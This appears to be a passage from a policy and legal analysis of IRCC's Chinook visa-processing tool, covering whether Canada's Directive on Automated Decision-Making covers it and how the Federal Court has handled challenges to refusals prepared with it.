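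The strategy is less of an admission than Bellissimo suggests. He counts the routing of files among the "program" uses, but IRCC puts triage and summaries in the lowest tier, as tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". The Government of Canada's scope guide, however, says the directive covers triage by machine-defined complexity and summaries that help an officer determine eligibility. IRCC may have had more routine tasks in mind, since its detailed examples for that tier are human resources work and access to information requests. But its list also includes "triaging applications", which is hard to reconcile with the guide.

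The risk tiers apply only to AI. IRCC would probably classify an AI system that matched applications against warning signs as a medium-risk use. Chinook does something similar with keywords, but it falls outside the tiers because IRCC says it contains no AI.

### Chinook's functions under the scope guide

Much of the guide's test is easy to apply because officers use Chinook on real visa applications. The remaining questions are whether the tool assists officers' judgment and whether its age exempts it from the Directive.

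IRCC's usual defence is weak on the first point. The department told MPs in 2024 that Chinook "supports decision-makers" but does not make or recommend decisions. That answer was reasonable under the directive's old scope clause, but under the guide, supporting decision-makers is enough. However, the Government of Canada did not publish the guide until 24 June 2024, four months after that briefing. The guide also excludes clerical work, so the directive may cover some of Chinook's functions and not others.

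**File management** is the easiest to exclude because arranging applications by their recorded status does not assess the applicant. It resembles the guide's example of checking that every mandatory field is complete before a form moves on. The situation would be different if officers used keywords to decide which files to open first. IRCC denied this in 2022 and 2023, but it also said that positive keywords identify applications that may need faster processing. If someone acts on such an alert, the keyword has affected the order of work, even if the software did not move the file.

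**The spreadsheet view** is harder to classify. The guide counts providing information to an officer as partial automation, and one of its examples is presenting information from multiple sources. IRCC can reply that Chinook takes its data from one database, GCMS, and that the guide illustrates this example with data matching, which involves more than displaying data. It can add that if showing data to an officer were enough, GCMS itself and even a PDF reader would be automated decision systems. This reply is good if the spreadsheet reproduces everything the officer needs, but weaker if someone selected the fields that matter most, because the spreadsheet then looks like a summary of client information for determining eligibility, which the guide puts in scope. IRCC could help resolve this by publishing a blank copy of the spreadsheet with its column headings.

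**Risk indicators** best support the critics' case. An alert that appears when an application contains a certain word follows a simple rule, although IRCC's technologies page states that Chinook uses "no rules". Officers choose the words from experience, and the guide covers systems that rely on criteria people developed using their "experience, judgment, discretion and critical thought". The officer deciding the application then sees the alert. The alert also combines the officers' word list with GCMS data, which weakens the claim that Chinook merely displays one database.

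IRCC's best answer is that the guide excludes software that automatically sends an email to an employee or inbox "based on defined keywords". It could argue that an indicator is a note from one officer to another, sent by spreadsheet. But a warning tells the officer that a particular person's application gives cause for concern, which routing an email does not do. A poorly chosen warning could repeat a stereotype across thousands of files. Because IRCC does not track indicators globally, it would struggle to find out whether they affect some nationalities more than others.

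In its *Government Response to the Twelfth Report*, the Government of Canada acknowledged a related risk. It described a pilot study of refusal rates in Nigeria and said that IRCC would develop positive and negative risk indicators, based on data and individual circumstances, "to address any historical exclusion". It did not say that these would be added to Chinook or that Chinook's existing indicators were biased. Still, it is hard to describe indicators as clerical if they may need correcting for past exclusion.

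The effect of Chinook's **help with reasons** depends on when an officer uses it. If the officer decides to refuse an application and then records the explanation in Chinook, the tool saves typing. If the officer starts from a menu of standard refusal wording, the menu may influence which reasons the officer considers, and a ready-made paragraph can make a thin analysis look complete. The guide includes tools that recommend one or more options to a decision-maker, but a list of phrases is not obviously a recommendation. IRCC would need to show how the wording appears on screen and how often officers change it before anyone could judge this function properly.

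The indicators alone are probably enough to bring Chinook within the guide's definition, even if most of the tool is clerical.

### Does Chinook's age exempt it?

Chinook's age gives IRCC a stronger defence. The tool was about two years old at the directive's April 2020 cut-off, so the original version is exempt regardless of what it does. However, IRCC does not make this argument for Chinook on its technologies page.

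The exemption would end if IRCC significantly modified the tool. The move from Excel to the cloud, which IRCC planned to finish by the end of the 2022–23 financial year, could be such a change. In February 2024, IRCC still described the project as in early development, with completion expected in 2023. The guide exempts an "as-is" migration, and making the new version fully bilingual, as IRCC intended, would not change how officers decide, but new analytical features would end the exemption.

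Changes to the Excel version could matter just as much. If IRCC added the indicator module after April 2020, that would probably count as an upgrade to what the tool can do. Adding a keyword to an existing module looks like routine maintenance. IRCC's briefings do not give dates for the modules or list the versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exemption still holds. IRCC, which can tell, should have to show that the tool has not changed in any way that matters.

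### The promised impact assessment

In a report on refusals of foreign students tabled in May 2022, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration recommended that IRCC publish information about Chinook, consult the public on new technologies, and put the tool through an AIA and an independent race-equity review. It also called for a published third-party audit, independent oversight, and a Gender-based Analysis Plus.

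The government agreed to the AIA later that year. Its *Government Response to the Eighth Report* said that Chinook does not itself make decisions, but that IRCC would "take the opportunity" to complete and publish an AIA as part of the move to the cloud. The government also promised the Gender-based Analysis Plus, including a review of race equity. It did not promise an audit, but said IRCC would accept a third-party review if the AIA required one.

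IRCC was to do the AIA "as per Treasury Board Secretariat's advice". This is the closest thing to a stated Treasury Board view on Chinook, but it is ambiguous. The Secretariat may have advised that the directive applied, or suggested an AIA as good practice for a tool outside the rules. The phrase "take the opportunity" supports the second reading. Either way, the officials who oversee the directive apparently saw some point in an AIA of Chinook.

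In November 2022, the Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration made another request, this time for mandatory independent assessment and oversight of Chinook by IT security experts. The government offered the committee a technical briefing and a demonstration of the tool to clarify whether such measures would be suitable. The government was also considering a standing external ethics body, but warned that extra requirements could make IRCC less "agile".

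In October 2023, IRCC told MPs that it expected to finish both the AIA and the Gender-based Analysis Plus that fall. Its list of published AIAs that December did not include Chinook, and in February 2024 it was still giving MPs fall 2023 as the expected date. In June 2026, its technologies page listed the AIA as "in progress", and there is no sign that IRCC has published it since.

The slow move to the cloud may explain part of the delay, since IRCC had tied the two together and may not have wanted to assess a spreadsheet it was about to replace. That was a fair reason to wait a few months, but a poor one to wait more than three years while officers could go on using the tool. IRCC has also continued to produce AIAs. According to the Open Government Portal, it released one for study permit extensions in November 2025.

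The result could matter more to refused applicants than the AIA for the triage system did. The Level II duty to explain denials has little effect on the triage system because that system doesn't issue denials. Officers can use Chinook when they refuse someone like Kofi, and a Level II rating would strengthen his case for being told whether an indicator had flagged his application and where the wording of his refusal came from.

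## What the Federal Court has decided

Refused applicants have repeatedly challenged Chinook in the Federal Court since 2022. The court has never held that using the tool is unfair in itself, but it has overturned several refusals that officers prepared with Chinook. No published judgment appears to have applied the directive or reviewed the triage system.

The Supreme Court of Canada set the modern test for such cases in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), and Justice Shirzad Ahmed summarised it in the Federal Court's decision in *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). A decision is reasonable if the officer's reasoning is coherent and justifies the result in light of the facts and the law. The applicant must show a serious flaw, and the judge does not reweigh the evidence. The judge decides separately whether the process was fair, without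 deferring to the officer. Courts require only a low level of fairness in visa cases, partly because foreign nationals have no unqualified right to enter Canada. An applicant who wins normally gets a new decision from a different officer, not a visa.

### Is using Chinook unfair in itself?

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied for a work permit to start a business installing and servicing elevators. An officer in Ankara refused him in March 2022, partly because his forecast of more than C$540,000 in first-year profits was speculative. Haghshenas argued that Chinook was artificial intelligence and that its use had made the process unfair. He also said the decision could not be reasonable until someone explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

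In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court dismissed the case. He found that an officer had made the decision and that the court had to assess that decision and the record "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". He said that doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

Two months later, Ahmed rejected a similar argument in *Raja*. Afzal Raja, who owned a restaurant in Iran and wanted to open one in Ontario, argued that Chinook let officers work through applications too fast to assess them properly. Ahmed dismissed the case because Raja had no evidence that the tool had made the process unfair for him.

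The officer mistakenly wrote that Raja was not listed as a director of his company, although its articles of incorporation listed him. Ahmed considered this a minor error that did not undermine the decision as a whole. The error could have come from a hurried reading or an incomplete summary, but the judgment does not show which.

The same lawyer represented both men. *Fair Process*, Tao's 2025 master's thesis at the University of British Columbia, places the two cases in a series, most of which this lawyer argued using nearly identical arguments. The court has therefore considered the question afresh fewer times than it has dismissed such cases.

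Later applicants were also unsuccessful. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes two of their cases. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the applicant argued that similar refusals for her whole family showed that the officer had relied on Chinook. The court said that the family had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), a visitor visa case, there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that an applicant would in any event need "clear evidence" that the tool had made a decision unfair or unreasonable. Mondaq suggests that a new standard of proof may be developing, but "clear evidence" may only mean that applicants need evidence from their own case.

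The law firm Pushor Mitchell's article *Are Decision-Makers Being Replaced with AI?* (2024) cites similar rulings in *Khorasgani* (2023) and *Kumar* (2024). It concludes that the court is "not currently concerned" about the effect of AI on fairness, which goes too far. The court rejected a general objection to the tool, but in *Raja*, Ahmed expressly left applicants free to show that Chinook had caused unfairness in a particular case.

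### Did *Haghshenas* approve the use of AI?

Brown agreed in *Haghshenas* that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence". This contradicts IRCC, which told MPs before and after the judgment that Chinook uses no AI. Brown did not define "artificial intelligence" or identify the evidence for his remark. According to Tao, who has a copy of the applicant's court record, the refusal did not disclose that the officer had used Chinook.

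The result did not depend on this point, because Brown held that AI was irrelevant either way. But the remark has affected how lawyers read the case. *Aye-Aye to AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, called it the first reported Canadian decision on whether AI assistance in administrative decisions is appropriate, and suggested that it might encourage wider use of AI.

In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court called Chinook "in essence an information management system". He had affidavits about the tool and the cross-examination of an officer who had used it, so his description rests on better evidence than the one in *Haghshenas*. It also fits IRCC's account. If he is right, *Haghshenas* was about a spreadsheet and offers little guidance on a system that does use machine learning.

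### When stock reasons miss the applicant's case

Applicants have done better by challenging the officer's reasons. Farshid Safarian, a 32-year-old industrial engineer from Iran, wanted to take an MBA in Canada. The officer doubted his plan because Safarian had studied a different field, had held the same job for seven years, and had a letter from his employer that promised a promotion but didn't mention a raise.

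In *Safarian v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court set the refusal aside and called these reasons "devoid of logic". He reasoned that people often take an MBA after working in another field, and that the promised promotion was a clear benefit. Much of the officer's wording was boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Grammond did not object to boilerplate itself, but he had to be satisfied that the officer had considered the facts.

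Five days later, he overturned another refusal in *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work in tourism and planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. She applied to take a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management. The officer refused her application in three stock sentences, saying that the course was at a lower level than her earlier studies, seemed redundant, and was not worth the cost.

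Grammond thought the officer had picked out a few facts, produced reasons "by ticking boxes that correspond to those facts", and overlooked the hotel. The file recorded that Chinook had been used. He did not know whether the tool had caused the problem, but warned that if it gave an officer "a truncated vision of the application", the decision might well be unreasonable.

This is the closest the court has come to accepting the critics' account of how Chinook could affect a decision. It would also help Kofi argue that an officer's reasons ignored important evidence if the officer overlooked his employer's letter. He would not have to prove why the officer missed it.

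The government cannot easily fix such reasons afterwards. In *Safarian*, the minister's lawyer offered a better argument for the refusal, but Grammond would not consider it because the officer had not made it. *Federal Court remits case* (Carolino, 2026) reported a similar result in *Bista* (2026), where the court would not let the minister's lawyer fill gaps in an officer's refusal of a study permit.

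### *Mehrara* and the deleted records

Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers went further and tried to find out what part Chinook played in the decision. Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business until the pandemic stopped it. She had a place on a management course at Royal Roads University and planned to bring her son while her husband stayed in Iran. The officer doubted that she would go home and could not see how the course fitted her career.

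Justice Battista set aside the refusals of Mehrara's study permit and her son's visa. The officer had not explained why Mehrara's ties to Iran were weak even though her husband was staying there, or why her detailed study plan was unconvincing. The judge found no sufficient connection between these failures of reasoning and Chinook.

Mehrara had also argued that Chinook "fettered" the officer's discretion, meaning it stopped her from making an independent decision. As evidence, Mehrara's lawyers pointed to the officer's failure to produce user manuals, the similarity between her affidavit and another officer's, and their estimate of how little time she had for the file. Battista called these concerns speculative. A government lawyer might have supplied the shared wording, and the government disputed the estimate. He also refused to make an exception for Chinook cases to the long-standing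 presumption that officers have considered all the evidence.

The other dispute was about missing records, because every day IRCC deletes the material that Chinook generates. Mehrara's lawyers said the court could not review the refusal properly without the officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet. The court had already faced this problem in *Ocran* (2022) but decided that case on other grounds, according to *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, an article from CILA, an immigration lawyers' association.

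Justice Battista held that the court could review the decision without the officer's working notes. The case was mainly about a mismatch between Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons, and he had both. The working notes recorded passing thoughts that the final reasons replaced, and everything else in the spreadsheet was also in the Global Case Management System (GCMS). The file showed that no risk indicator had matched, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.

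The evidence also revealed more about Chinook than IRCC had told MPs in its briefings. One module gives officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt, and Battista wrote that officers use it "to make the decision". If that is accurate, officers have these reasons available while they are still deciding.

Tao, who gave expert evidence for Mehrara, described a separate program, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. It searches incoming temporary resident applications for patterns that algorithms have linked to past fraud and other bad outcomes. IRCC can use the trends this tool finds as risk indicators in Chinook. Battista considered the resulting concerns about bias legitimate, although there was also evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between the two tools. Chinook's warnings may therefore reflect data mining as well as officers' experience, which strengthens the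 case for assessing Chinook under the directive.

The judge ended with a warning about future cases, especially those with risk indicators. He wrote that deleting the material daily "may not reflect best practice", and that the duty to justify public power would be "hollow without a basic understanding" of how officials exercise it. He did not order IRCC to keep the material. Otchengco, in *Examining the Role of Chinook in Immigration Decision-Making*, reads the warning as leaving room for later challenges.

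### The problem of proof

Applicants must connect the tool to an error in their own case, but IRCC holds the records that might show the connection and destroys some of them. Battista said that applicants should ask the court to order IRCC to produce missing documents. Mehrara's lawyers had not done so because there was nothing left to produce. Karas (2026) calls this a "black box" problem in *AI and accountability* and observes that applicants have had more success challenging specific faults in an officer's reasoning.

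Battista's approach works well when the error is visible in the reasons. Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara all won without proving that Chinook had any effect. The approach works less well when a tool makes an officer more likely to refuse but the written reasons look sound. Suppose a stereotyped keyword triggers a warning about Kofi, and a suspicious officer then writes a careful refusal based on Kofi's new job and lack of travel. A judge comparing the evidence with the reasons might find nothing wrong. GCMS should record the match, so Kofi could rely on Battista's warning, but he would still need to learn what the keyword was and why IRCC chose it.

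Tao argues more broadly that boilerplate may be a symptom of officers deciding applications in bulk, so a court that looks only at the reasons can miss the cause. He also questions the presumption that officers have read everything, because he believes the technology reduces what they consider. Tao is not a neutral observer. Battista admitted his 1,105-page affidavit but gave no weight to the parts that were legal argument. Still, his point about bulk decisions identifies a limit of judicial review, which examines one file at a time and may miss a pattern across thousands of refusals.

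Many disputes also end before a judge can examine the process. The government can offer to reopen an application if the applicant drops the case, and most applicants accept because litigation is slow and expensive. According to Tao, IRCC increasingly refuses reopened applications again, sometimes with the same boilerplate.

Paul Daly, a law professor, considers judicial review a poor way to find out how the government uses technology. In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published on Administrative Law Matters, he writes that *Mehrara* entitles applicants to know "not much at all", unless the reasons themselves suggest that a tool made the decision unfair or unreasonable. He knew of no such case in any Canadian court. Daly advises critics to concentrate on access to information requests and changes to the law.

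The court has required more disclosure in a case with higher stakes. In *Ali* (2024), as Tao recounts, a tribunal had stripped a man of refugee protection after the government compared photographs of him with those of a Kenyan student. Battista, again the judge, held that the man was entitled to know how the government had found and compared the pictures, and that its lawyer's assurance that no facial recognition software was involved was not enough. A visitor is owed less procedural fairness than someone who may be sent back to persecution, so *Ali* would not give Kofi the same right. But it shows that the court can require information about a method before anyone has proved that it caused an error.

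### What officers' decision notes add

Haghshenas complained that he had not received the officer's notes with his refusal letter, and Raja complained that he had received them only after requesting reasons through the court. Neither judge found this unfair. IRCC now sends decision notes with refusal letters for most temporary resident applications and, since 26 May 2026, for most permanent residence applications, according to its *Explaining application refusals* (2025). The practice covers visitor visas, study permits and work permits, but not humanitarian applications.

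The notes can help applicants see whether an officer overlooked their evidence, and so whether a court case is worth bringing. They are less useful for finding out about software because, according to Tao, they generally copy the officer's last entry in GCMS but leave out the time stamp and any statement that Chinook was used. The court learned from such a statement in the full notes that Chinook had helped to process Khosravi's and Mehrara's applications.

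IRCC may also remove sensitive passages. It tells applicants who go to court that they should state they have not received the reasons, even if they have a decision note, so that the court can request the complete version.

### Can an applicant enforce the directive?

The judges in *Haghshenas*, *Raja*, *Safarian*, *Khosravi* and *Mehrara* did not mention the directive. It is binding inside government. The Treasury Board's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* says that a directive "sets mandatory requirements" for how federal organisations operate. That does not give applicants a right to enforce it, and Tao reports that several scholars consider it largely unenforceable. A missing impact assessment alone would probably not be enough to overturn a refusal.

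An applicant might still use the directive indirectly. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectations, officials may have to follow a procedure that they have clearly promised. Raja relied on the two-week processing time on IRCC's website, but Ahmed rejected the argument because the promise had to be "clear, unambiguous and unqualified" and the website warned of delays. The directive's duty to explain denials is a firmer commitment than that processing time. But the applicant would first have to show that the directive covered the tool, which IRCC denies for Chinook. Even then, the doctrine would protect only the procedure, not the outcome.

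A judge could also treat the directive as evidence of what procedural fairness requires, since guidelines can help define it. No judge appears to have accepted either argument in a case about IRCC's software.

IRCC has firmer support in the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which since 2015 has allowed officers to use automated systems, including to make decisions, if the minister makes the systems available to them. Tao thinks it is arguable whether this covers machine learning that IRCC adopted later, but nobody has tested the point in court. He notes that prisoners who challenged the algorithms used to assess them had a stronger basis because corrections legislation contains duties of disclosure and accuracy. The Canadian Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law* calls for provisions on AI and automated decision-making in the immigration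 Act and its regulations. If those provisions included similar duties, applicants would have a much clearer basis for going to court.

### Why the triage system is hard to challenge

The triage system produces no refusal for a court to review. Ana, whose eligibility it approved, has no reason to sue. Kofi could challenge the officer's refusal, but his ranking was an earlier step, and courts generally wait for a final decision. By then, IRCC could argue that the ranking was irrelevant because the officer never saw it.

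An applicant would also struggle to get the triage records. According to Tao, IRCC often redacts triage details when applicants request their files. The court's rules require IRCC to produce "all relevant documents" in its possession, but it is unclear whether these include the triage system's rules or a log of how the system sorted an application.

A long wait would not be enough by itself either. Haghshenas waited about five months for a decision and Raja more than eight, and neither persuaded the court that the delay was unfair. Their cases did not concern triage, but Kofi would face the same objection unless he could show that the delay was unreasonable or had harmed him. Missing his sister's wedding might help him show harm, but he would still have to prove that the ranking had caused the delay.

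A British lawsuit by the campaign group Foxglove went further, and in August 2020 the Home Office agreed to abandon an algorithm for sorting visa applications. British public bodies have a "duty of candour" to disclose relevant information in judicial review, and Canadian law imposes no equivalent duty. Tao suggests the prospect of disclosure may have encouraged the British settlement.
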